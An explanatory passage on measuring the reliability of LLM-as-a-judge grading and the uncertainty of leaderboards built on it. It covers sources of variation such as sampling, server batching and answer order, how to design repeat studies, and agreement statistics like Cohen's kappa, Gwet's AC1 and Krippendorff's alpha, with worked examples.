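# Measuring the reliability of AI judges and the uncertainty of the rankings built on them

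## What the reliability of an automated judge is

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of having one large language model grade the answers of others. Developers use it for work that has no answer key, such as summaries, advice or long reports, and for volumes of text that would be too expensive for humans to grade. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) gave the practice its name and introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions that researchers still use to test judges. Many public leaderboards now rely on these grades. But a language model can give the same answer a different grade the second time, which can change the ranking. Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated under stated conditions.

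A judge is a language model together with its grading prompt and settings, because changing any of these can change the grades. The systems are the models or products whose answers the judge grades. An item is one prompt with the answer, or pair of answers, that the judge receives. A run is one call to the judge on one item.

### From grades to a leaderboard

In pointwise judging, the judge receives a question and one answer and returns a score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, in which the judge writes out its reasoning and then rates the answer from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise judging, the judge receives two answers to the same question, labelled A and B, and picks the better one or, if the prompt allows, declares a tie. Either kind of prompt can include a reference answer, which helps on factual questions where the judge's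 own knowledge may be incomplete.

Pointwise and pairwise judging can give different impressions of the same answers. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times by each method. On a ten-point scale, the two answers' average pointwise scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, yet in pairwise mode the same judges kept picking winners. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so the result is a stress test, but pairwise verdicts in general record a narrow margin and a wide one as the same win.

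Pointwise scores only need to be averaged over items and sorted to make a leaderboard. Pairwise verdicts must first be turned into a score for each system. The simplest way is to compare every system with one fixed baseline. In an early version of this method that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, GPT-4-Turbo compared each system with GPT-3.5-Turbo on 350 prompts, once in each answer order, for 700 verdicts. A win earned 10 points, a tie 5 and a loss 0, and a decisive win or loss counted three times. A system with 400 wins, 100 ties and 200 losses, none of them decisive, would score (4,000 + 500) / 700, or about 6.4. The alternative is to compare systems with one another and fit a strength to each, as in chess ratings.

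Current leaderboards combine several of these steps. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a benchmark of 91 office tasks on which judges make pass-or-fail checks of single submissions and pairwise comparisons between submissions. One judge, drawn from a panel of three, decides each check or comparison. The company combines all the results into one Elo rating (the scale used in chess), subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and gives the resulting score a 15% weight in its overall index. The site shows one number per model, which includes noise from each of these steps.

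### Repeating a verdict and getting it right

Validity is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and a judge can be reliable without being valid. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a thermometer whose readings are consistent but wrong because they are always two degrees too high.

In the extreme case, a judge always picks the first answer. If system X's answer comes first in 100 pairs, X wins 100 to 0 on every run, so the judge agrees with itself perfectly. If the answers are swapped, X loses 100 to 0. The verdicts contain no information about the answers, and no number of identical reruns would reveal this. Real judges show milder forms of the same fault. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found two among 21 judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that agreed with themselves almost perfectly across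 runs but markedly favoured one position.

Making a judge more repeatable does not necessarily make it more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) had three open models label summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source articles. With random sampling switched off, each judge always returned the same label, and balanced accuracy against human labels (the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes) was 58.4%, 69.3% and 79.2%. A majority vote over three sampled runs, whose labels could vary, was more accurate for all three models, at 61.4%, 72.3% and 80.6%.

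Reliability belongs to a particular number (one verdict, one average, one place in a ranking), not to a judge as such. If a judge picks the better answer 70% of the time and errs independently on each item, any single verdict is unreliable, but the average over a thousand items is quite steady. Stanford AIMS Lab holds that a procedure which gives different results every time cannot be measuring anything about the model. That is true when the output is pure noise, but it is too strong for a judge like this one.

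Papers use "reliability" in different senses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) counts accuracy and resistance to bias as parts of it. The narrower sense, whether a judge repeats itself, has the practical advantage that it can be checked without human labels. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) checks this first and compares a judge with people only if it passes.

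### Where the variation comes from

A score can change for at least seven reasons, and averaging does not fix all of them. Averaging shrinks an error only if the error varies across the grades being averaged. If a judge gives every answer half a point too much, its average will also be half a point too high, however many answers it grades. In the table, "more runs" means repeated calls with everything else held fixed, and "more judges" means averaging the grades of several judges.

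| Source of variation | Do more runs reduce it? | Do more items? | Do more judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling of the judge's output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serving hardware and load | Only if conditions differ between runs | Largely | Largely |
| Order of the two answers | No | Only if the order varies between items | Only if the judges lean in different directions |
| Wording of the grading prompt | No | Only the part peculiar to each item | Only the part peculiar to each judge |
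| Choice and version of the judge | No | Only the part peculiar to each item | Yes, except for errors that all the judges share |
| Regeneration of the system's answer | No | Yes | No |
| Choice of test items | No | Yes | No |

Sampling is the most familiar reason a judge's verdict varies between runs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how often it draws something other than the most likely token. If the verdict "A" has a probability of 60% and "B" has 40%, repeated calls will return them in about that proportion. On MT-Bench, the most consistent of the three judges Haldar and Hockenmaier tested returned the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the items.

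Setting the temperature to zero stops the random draw but does not guarantee identical output. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the remaining variation mainly to server load. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests in batches whose size depends on how many people are using the service, and the batch size can change the order of addition. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also examines the effect of the type and number of graphics processors. These shifts are tiny, and according to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) they hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 but do matter between about 0.2 and 0.8, which for a judge means the close calls. Ten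 runs in a single minute of light traffic may therefore understate how much a judge would vary over a month.

The order of the answers affects only pairwise judging. Judging each pair in both orders, as *Chatbot Arena* did, cancels a constant bias towards one position. But a judge that always picks the first answer still gives no information about which answer is better, because every pair comes out as a draw.

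The effect of wording is harder to isolate, because a verdict that changes under a new prompt might also have changed if the old one had been run again. *JudgeSense* (2026) therefore compares each judge's agreement across two equivalent wordings with its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. Over 25 judges and 880 items, rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve the problem. In *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026), it made a Qwen judge's verdicts more consistent, but the estimated effect of wording rose nearly fivefold. The solution is to average over several wordings, provided they all ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires them to share the rubric, the answer format and the scoring mode. A prompt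 that changes any of these may be measuring something else.

In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models graded one another's MT-Bench answers, and three different models came first, depending on the judge. Gemini 3 Flash as judge gave the three strongest systems 9.88, 9.71 and 9.62, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same three 8.68, 8.49 and 8.52. Gemini was more lenient by over a point, but the winner was the same because the gap was nearly equal for all three systems. Leniency changes the ranking when a judge favours particular systems. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, came last by the panel's average but tied for first when it was its own judge.

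How much the choice of judge affects scores depends on the task. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the identity of the judge explained about seven times as much of the variation in scores as the prompting strategy did, but it explained almost none of the variation in machine translation. For measurement purposes, a new version of a judge is a new judge, so Artificial Analysis publishes the exact version and reasoning setting of each model on its panels.

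The last two rows of the table have nothing to do with the judge. A system asked the same question twice will often write two different answers, and detecting this variation requires fresh answers or more items, because rerunning the judge on one stored answer cannot show it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of pairs of models on the same questions and found that this variation typically added more noise than the choice of questions. On MT-Bench, however, Zhu and colleagues estimated the noise from this variation at about zero for both Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

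The choice of items counts as noise only when a claim extends beyond the exact questions in the benchmark. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates accuracy on those questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Item noise matters to most people who consult a leaderboard, because they want to know how a system will do on their own questions.

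### Putting a number on the uncertainty

If a study were repeated many times, each time with new items of the same kind, the average score would vary a little. The standard error is the typical size of that variation or, more exactly, the standard deviation of the average across the repeats. We can estimate it from a single study by dividing the standard deviation of the item scores, s, by the square root of the number of items, n.

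Say a judge gives a system the scores 7, 9, 6, 8, 8, 5, 9, 7, 10 and 6 on ten items. The average is 7.5, the standard deviation is 1.58, and the standard error is 1.58 / √10 = 0.5. Because of the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many items.

A confidence interval turns this into a range. The usual 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here about 6.5 to 8.5. The 95% describes the procedure rather than this one range. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals made this way should contain the true value. The share that actually do is called the coverage. A 95% interval with 80% coverage misses the true value 20% of the time instead of 5%.

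The bootstrap gives a similar range without a formula, which makes it useful for quantities such as ratings or ranks that have no simple one. It treats the sampled items as a stand-in for the population they came from. It draws ten items at random from the original ten, putting each back before the next draw, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. One resample might have scores of 7, 7, 6, 8, 5, 5, 9, 7, 10 and 6, with an average of 7.0. Another might have 7, 9, 9, 8, 8, 9, 7, 7, 10 and 6, with an average of 8.0. The bootstrap repeats this 10,000 times, sorts the averages, and removes the lowest and highest 2.5%. For these scores, the remaining range is 6.6 to 8.4, slightly narrower than the range from the formula. With only ten items, both ranges are somewhat too narrow.

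Resampling items captures the uncertainty from the choice of items and from anything else that varies independently between items, including the judge's random sampling and, if the system wrote one answer per item, the randomness in that answer. It cannot capture error from anything that stayed fixed throughout the study, such as the choice of judge. Suppose the target is the average score across all the judges one might reasonably have used, and the judge in the example scores 0.3 points above it. With 40 items, the standard error is 0.25 and the interval usually includes the target, but with 1,000 items the standard error falls to 0.05 and the interval almost never includes it.

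Messing found this pattern in 4,676 Chatbot Arena matches, graded by three judges under five wordings each. Nominal 95% intervals from a single judge and wording covered the average over all combinations reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The same intervals would have been sound for the score that one judge gives under one prompt.

Someone who relies on a judge-based leaderboard needs to know whether the judge repeats its verdict when it receives the same item again, how precise a system's score is given the items, runs and judges behind it, and which places in the ranking the data support. A good answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. If a score rests on only ten items, it may be uncertain by nearly a point either way even when the judge repeats every verdict. An erratic judge may still yield a precise average over thousands of items,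 and even precise scores can be too close together to rank. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, reran its judge ten times on 200 instances per task and obtained 95% intervals between 0.009 and 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow enough to tell strong systems from weak ones but about as wide as the gaps between neighbours in the table, and *MÖVE* advises reading its ranking as broad tiers.

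## Designing a repeat study

In a repeat study, a developer stores the systems' answers to a sample of items and has the judge grade each item more than once. In the simplest version, the judge grades 200 items twice and the developer counts how many verdicts change. The count depends on which items are chosen, what stays fixed between runs and when the runs take place, so two studies of the same judge can produce very different figures.

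### Which items to repeat

The items should be a random sample of those the judge grades in real use, because a judge's verdicts vary mostly on close calls. In Yagubyan's stress test with closely matched answers, on average 13.6% of the runs on each question differed from the judge's most common verdict. The average was 2.9% for the 14 questions with the most consistent verdicts and 23.6% for the other 15. If nine in ten questions had been like those 14, the overall average would have been about 5%.

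The same judge can be much more consistent in one study than in another. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 compare two Gemini models on 80 prompts, ten times each, and two runs disagreed 2.9% of the time. When Haiku compared ten varied models with an old GPT-4 baseline on 500 prompts, the figure fell to 0.13%. Ayyagari also changed the verdict format between the two tests, so the items may not explain the whole drop. Researchers who care most about near-ties can add a second sample of close pairs, but should report its result separately.

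### What to hold fixed

The developer should generate the systems' answers once and store them for every repeat, since new answers would add variation from the systems to variation from the judge. Every part of the judge must also stay the same. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) lists six parts: the exact model version, the template that formats the conversation, the grading instructions, the decoding settings such as temperature, the parser (the code that extracts the verdict from the judge's text), and the hardware and software that serve the model.

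The parser, which extracts the verdict from each response, is easy to overlook. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of the responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro had no readable verdict because they reached the length limit before the judge gave one. Ayyagari then made the service return every response in a fixed format with a field for the verdict, after which at least 99.8% of verdicts were usable. A study should decide in advance how to count unreadable responses, because dropping them leaves only the runs in which the judge worked properly.

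Settings also need checking, because the service may not apply them. In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) audited judges on commercial servers. They lost a batch of 100 calls because an instruction to switch off the model's reasoning never reached the server. One provider refused a temperature of zero, and another ignored a length limit that its documentation described as firm.

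### What to vary

Each design below changes one thing between runs.

| Design | What changes between runs | What makes the verdicts differ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical repeats | Nothing the user controls | Run noise (sampling and server conditions) |
| Swapped order | Which answer comes first | Order effects, plus run noise |
| Reworded prompt | Phrasing of the same instructions | Wording effects, plus run noise |
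| Repeats on another day | The date | Changes in the service, plus run noise |
| Another judge | The model | Differences between judges, plus run noise in both |

Run noise appears in every row, so every study needs identical repeats as a baseline. If 15% of verdicts change when the answers swap places, but 12% change on identical repeats, answer order accounts for little of the change.

For the order test, the analysis has to track which answer won, not which label the judge returned. A judge that always prefers system X will return "A" in one order and "B" in the other, although its verdict is the same. Keeping the order fixed within each set of repeats also helps. Yagubyan randomised the order from run to run, so the 13.6% mixes order effects with run noise. Ayyagari ran ten repeats in each order, and Haiku's disagreement between runs was almost the same in both (2.86% and 2.89%). The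 same system won overall in both orders. But one system was clearly stronger, and order matters most when the answers are close.

To test the effect of wording, Yagubyan ran two equivalent prompts 20 times each on ten questions with two judges, and compared the majority verdicts. The two prompts produced different majorities in 5 of the 20 question-judge pairs. Taking a majority removes most of the random variation between runs, but the majority can still change by chance when a judge is evenly split on a question.

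Replacing the judge changed the majority verdict on 7 of Yagubyan's 29 questions. But agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may make the same mistakes. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), two judges from different companies, Haiku and Flash-Lite, each matched the human conclusion on 22 of 23 comparisons between systems. Both were wrong on the same comparison, so adding the second judge did not reveal the error.

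A crossed design combines several of these changes. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), five judges graded every item in both answer orders under three versions of the instructions, giving 30 judgments per item. Because the judges answered with a single token, the probability of each verdict was available directly and did not have to be estimated from repeated runs. This is less simple for a judge that writes out its reasoning first, because the probability of the verdict then depends on the reasoning it happened to write. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that generates and runs such tests for any combination of model and grading instructions.

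### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same output

Temperature 0 removes the random draw, but rounding still varies with the number of requests in the server's batch. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, because a seed controls the sampling and not the arithmetic behind the scores (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

Thinking Machines multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got an identical result every time. This is evidence against a common explanation for the remaining variation, which is that the processor does many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order.

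Batch size matters because it affects how the processor divides the long sums behind each token's score. When a batch is large, each core can take a whole sum. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split each sum between several cores and combine the parts. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If one core adds them from left to right, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 100. If two cores take half each, they get 100 and 0.8, which add to 100.8 and round to 101. Real computers keep more digits, so the discrepancy is far smaller.

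If the two best tokens have nearly the same score, even that can change which one scores higher. The model then continues from the new token, and everything it writes afterwards may be different.

Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The responses kept diverging after that, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

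A judge that writes several hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict has several hundred points where repeat runs can diverge, compared with one for a judge that answers with a single token. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found this divergence especially pronounced in reasoning models.

In 2025, Thinking Machines proposed a remedy called batch-invariant inference, in which the software adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 texts came out identical. But it is slower, and in a separate speed test a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, adopted the method. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that deterministic inference is still used mostly for debugging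 and verification because of its overhead, so users of a commercial service probably won't have it.

Temperature 0 still removes much of the noise. In Yagubyan's study, it cut the average share of dissenting runs from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Norman and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70% at temperature 1. A repeat study should use the temperature of the real evaluation, because a figure measured at 0 is a poor guide to a leaderboard that runs its judge at 1.

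### How many runs and how many items

Two runs per item are enough to estimate how often a judge disagrees with itself on average, but finding out which items are unstable takes more. If a judge gives the less common of two verdicts on an item 10% of the time, the chance of seeing both verdicts is 18% with two runs, 41% with five and 65% with ten. The share of items whose verdict changes at least once therefore grows with the number of runs, and is comparable across studies only if they used the same number. In Ayyagari's main experiment, two runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro disagreed on 4.9% of comparisons, but 12.5% of comparisons changed at least once in ten runs.

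Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for any published leaderboard and used ten. Even five say little about a single item: if a system loses all five, its true chance of winning that comparison could still be above 40%. (How many votes to average into one verdict is a separate question.)

Using more items makes the estimated disagreement rate more precise. With two runs, the verdicts on each item either agree or disagree, so the disagreement rate d is a proportion, and its standard error is √(d(1 − d)/n), where n is the number of items. If a judge changes its verdict on 28 of 200 items (14%), the standard error is √(0.14 × 0.86 / 200) = 0.0245. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 4.8 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 19%.

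A sample of 200 items is precise enough to tell a fairly steady judge from an erratic one, but not to tell a rate of 12% from one of 16%. Halving the margin of error takes 800 items, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,160. Running the judge more times on a handful of items is a poor substitute for adding items. Yagubyan ran each judge 50 times on 29 questions, or 1,450 runs per judge, and the interval for one judge's average share of dissenting runs still ran from 7.7% to 19.4%.

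The formula is unreliable when disagreements are very rare. If none of 200 items changes, it gives a margin of zero, although the true rate could be as high as about 1.5% (the upper limit is roughly 3/n). A judge with a disagreement rate of 0.13%, like Haiku in Ayyagari's main experiment, would show no disagreement in about three out of four studies of this size.

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Ayyagari's main experiment had 5,000 comparisons on one benchmark, but they came from only 500 prompts, each answered by ten systems. If some prompts are harder to judge than others, they contain less information than 5,000 independent comparisons would. A small study should therefore use a different prompt for each item.

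### When to run the repeats

A service that caches responses may answer a repeated request with a stored copy, which makes the judge look perfectly consistent. Ayyagari recommends turning caching off in the provider's settings where possible. The fallback is to add a different meaningless string to the prompt on each run, although the results then also reflect a little of the judge's sensitivity to wording. Ayyagari's study did neither. Some verdicts did change, so the service cannot have cached everything, but partial caching would have hidden some changes. The true rates of change may therefore be higher, and some of the apparent difference between judges may come from caching.

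The order of the calls matters too. If a study makes all its calls with one answer order in the morning and the other in the afternoon, a change in the service will look like an effect of answer order. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* guards against this with a schedule that balances both the conditions over time and which condition each call follows. In a small study, alternating between conditions gives much of the same protection.

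Repeats should also cover the times of day when the real evaluation will run, because server load changes over the day. Zhu and Zhang tested whether waiting overnight makes a further difference.

### An audit of judges on shared servers

Zhu and Zhang wanted to find out whether a judge can tell from part of a worked solution whether the final answer will be correct. Before collecting data, they preregistered the study, including the level of repeatability the judge had to reach. The judge failed to reach it in two separate tests, and the project never got to its original question.

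In the first test, the judge estimated the probability that each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem was correct, and these probabilities gave a ranking. Zhu and Zhang repeated the measurement in the same session and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. The median correlation across 31 groups of four solutions was 0.400, below the required 0.90.

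The probabilities had changed by a median of only 0.0067, but the smallest gap between two solutions in a group was typically about 0.0000000003, so even tiny changes reordered the solutions. For about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all correct or all incorrect, so the judge had no difference in correctness to rank them by. The required median correlation of 0.90 was also stricter than it looks, because swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four solutions without ties lowers the correlation to 0.8. To meet the requirement, at least half of the groups had to keep exactly the same order.

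In the second test, a judge ranked ten solutions at once. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang sent 100 byte-identical copies of these requests, one for each of 100 original requests. The judge returned the same ranking for 78 of them, short of the required 99. The project made 52,988 request attempts in total, but the two main results come from the 31 groups and the 100 pairs of rankings.

To check whether possible overnight changes by the provider affected the rankings, Zhu and Zhang sent the same 100 requests in five sessions on each of two days. Two sessions on the same day gave identical rankings for a median of 80.5% of requests, compared with 80.0% for two sessions on different days. A second round over five days gave 81.5% and 81.0%, so waiting overnight added almost no disagreement beyond what already occurred within a day. Same-day agreement did vary between days, from 78.0% to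 82.5%. A repeat study can therefore capture most of the noise with sessions a few hours apart, but it needs several days to show how much the noise varies.

Changing the provider did not eliminate the instability. Median same-day agreement was 87.9% for DeepSeek's model, 85.0% for OpenAI's, 77.5% for Qwen and 74.0% for Mistral's. Users could not have spotted the instability from the technical details returned with each response. DeepSeek's service returned the same system identifier throughout, even though its rankings changed.

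Zhu and Zhang also ran an openly available model on their own server with batch-invariant software. When the server was quiet, 1.28% of rankings differed between runs. With eight other streams of requests running, 10.75% differed, or 8.4 times as many. These figures exclude malformed rankings. Under the preregistered rule, which counted malformed rankings as disagreements, the share rose 2.4-fold, from 7.2% to 17.0%. By either measure, heavy load produced about as much instability as the commercial services showed, but the experiment covered only one model on one server and cannot prove that load is the cause elsewhere. Batch-invariant software also does not always deliver the perfect repeatability that Thinking Machines obtained, so anyone who relies on it should test it under realistic load.

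Zhu and Zhang describe the task they constructed as a worst case. A ranking of ten solutions contains 45 pairs, and the ranking counts as changed if any one pair reverses. When many of the solutions are about equally good, many of the pairs can be reversed by a tiny disturbance. In the overnight test, 22 of the 100 rankings changed, and half of those differed only by a swap of two neighbours. The top solution stayed the same in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of all pairs kept their order. A leaderboard that compares clearly different systems may have a failure rate well below 22%.

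Zhu and Zhang consider it a mistake in their own design that they set both requirements without first measuring what such a judge could achieve. They estimate that a pilot with about 2% of the calls would have shown that the judge could meet neither requirement.

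## Measuring agreement between repeated verdicts

A repeat study produces a grid of verdicts, with a row for each item and a column for each run. The simplest summary is percent agreement, the share of items on which two runs gave the same verdict. If two runs match on 180 of 200 items, agreement is 90% and two-run disagreement is 10%. With more than two runs, the developer finds the share of all pairs of runs that disagree on each item, then averages over the items.

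### Two meanings of "flip rate"

The repeat flip rate is the share of runs on an item that differ from the judge's most common verdict. If a judge picks A in nine runs out of ten, its flip rate on that item is 10%. But two runs disagree whenever one says A and the other says B, which can happen in two ways, so the probability is 2p(1 − p) = 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. For a fairly steady judge, two-run disagreement is therefore nearly double the flip rate. At an even split, both are 50%. (With three possible verdicts, two-run disagreement is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.)

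Papers use "flip rate" for both quantities. Yagubyan means the share of dissenting runs, while Ayyagari means the share of pairs of runs that disagree, so Yagubyan's 13.6% and Ayyagari's 4.9% are not on the same scale. The formula holds for each item separately, so it can't convert one average into the other. Putting 13.6% into it gives 23.5%, whereas applying it to each question in Yagubyan's appendix and then averaging gives about 18%.

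The flip rate also depends on the number of runs. If a judge dissents from its usual verdict 40% of the time, the measured flip rate will average 24% with two runs and 30% with five, because the usual verdict is estimated from the same few runs. Two-run disagreement averages 48% regardless of the number of runs, so it is the better figure to compare across studies.

The order flip rate is the share of items on which the winner changes when the two answers swap places.

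### Correcting for chance

Some agreement is luck. A judge that ignored the answers and said "pass" at random 90% of the time would agree with itself on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each run used each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

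Suppose two judges each grade 200 items twice, and both agree with themselves on 180.

| | Pass both times | Fail both times | Pass, then fail | Fail, then pass | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 170 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| Judge 2 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 50% | 0.80 |

Judge 1 passes 180 of the 200 items in each run, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.44. Judge 2 passes half of the items, so chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80.

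### The dispute over lopsided labels

Statisticians disagree about whether the lower figure for Judge 1 is a fault in kappa. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* treats it as a fault. With two raters and two labels, it finds that the problem tends to appear once one label makes up more than about 60% of cases. In an extreme example from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, kappa is negative even though the raters agree on most cases.

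Critics of kappa have proposed two main replacements. The prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) sets chance agreement at one half for two labels, so it equals 2pₒ − 1, or 0.80 for both judges. Gwet's AC1 uses a chance term that shrinks as the labels become more lopsided. With two labels, this term is 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of one label. For Judge 1 the term is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* summarises Gwet's objection that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, including those not made by chance.

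The choice between Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 can change the conclusion. *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1* applied both to the same diagnoses of a personality disorder. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565, which is "moderate" agreement on a common scale, and AC1 was 0.757, which is "substantial".

The argument for kappa is that label frequencies are part of the task. *Navigating the Spectrum*, which compares an AI system with radiologists on chest X-rays, objects that PABAK discards this information, since it amounts to assuming that half of all patients have each disease. Of the 20 items that Judge 1 marked "fail" in the first run, it marked only 10 "fail" again in the second. If the purpose of the evaluation is to catch failures, 0.44 describes this judge better than 0.88. Reporting the repeat rate for each label avoids the dispute. Here the rate is 94% for "pass" (170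 of 180) and 50% for "fail" (10 of 20).

The case against kappa is stronger in pairwise judging, because the label frequencies can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. Suppose Judge 1's verdicts were "X wins" and "Y wins", and X's answer came first on half of the items in each column of the table. Kappa is 0.44 if the developer records which system won, but 0.80 if the developer records whether the first or the second answer won, because the same verdicts then produce Judge 2's row.

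Norman and colleagues describe an extreme case of this in RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with one good and one bad answer. The standard loading script put the good answer first in every pair, so the gold label was always "A" and kappa was zero for every judge, however accurate. After they randomised the order, the kappas were between 0.62 and 0.90.

Recent judge studies handle imbalanced labels differently. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa and reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures. This second practice loses less information because readers can see whether a low value comes from an erratic judge or from a rare label.

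### Graded labels and more than two runs

Plain kappa treats every disagreement as equally bad. On a five-point scale, a change from 4 to 5 counts as much as a change from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a cost:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed cost) / (average cost expected by chance)

With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the two grades, so a change from 1 to 5 is penalized four times as much as a change from 4 to 5. With quadratic weights, the penalty is the squared distance, so it is penalized sixteen times as much. Reports should specify the weights used. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) compared two judges on 60,568 records with a nine-level severity scale and obtained agreement scores of 0.285 with linear weights and 0.374 with quadratic weights.

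Krippendorff's alpha has the same form and accepts any number of runs, including different numbers for different items:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two runs on the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between two verdicts drawn at random from the whole study. For unordered labels, any mismatch counts as 1. For ordered labels, a larger gap counts for more, as in weighted kappa.

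Suppose a judge grades four items three times each and returns AAA, AAB, BBB and ABB. Each item has three pairs of runs, and four of the 12 pairs disagree, so Dₒ is 0.33. There are six As and six Bs in total, so each verdict differs from 6 of the other 11, and Dₑ is 6/11, or 0.55. Alpha is 1 − 0.33 / 0.55 = 0.39. For Judge 1, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa, and the same dispute over lopsided labels applies to it.

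Alpha describes the reliability of a single run, so extra runs make the estimate more precise but do not raise it. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs and saw no meaningful change.

### Choosing a measure and adding an interval

| What the developer wants to know | Measure |
|---|---|
| How many verdicts would change in a rerun | Two-run disagreement |
| Whether answer order affects the verdict | Order flip rate, next to two-run disagreement in a fixed order |
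| Whether two runs with unordered labels agree more than chance | Cohen's kappa |
| The same, for two runs with ordered grades | Weighted kappa, with the weights stated |
| The same, for three or more runs or missing verdicts | Krippendorff's alpha, with the distance stated |
| Whether a judge repeats a rare label | Repeat rate for each label |

Two-run disagreement belongs in every report because it is easy to interpret and does not depend on how the developer codes the labels. Kappa and alpha are more useful for comparing tasks with different numbers of labels. Conventional thresholds, such as an alpha of 0.8, are only rough guides, because the reliability a judge needs depends on how many verdicts the final score averages.

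The developer can compute a confidence interval for any of these measures by bootstrapping over items. Each resample has to keep all the runs of an item together, because drawing runs separately would break up the pairs whose agreement is being measured. The developer recomputes the whole statistic, including chance agreement, on each resample. If several items share a prompt, the developer should resample prompts instead of items.

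The interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.63 for Judge 1's kappa of 0.44, and from about 0.72 to 0.88 for Judge 2's kappa of 0.80. Judge 1's interval is much wider because it depends heavily on the few items that ever received a "fail". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against the textbook interval for Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa but handles several raters. It recommends a bootstrap script by Zapf, Castell and colleagues, who wrote *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016).

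### How often judges repeat themselves

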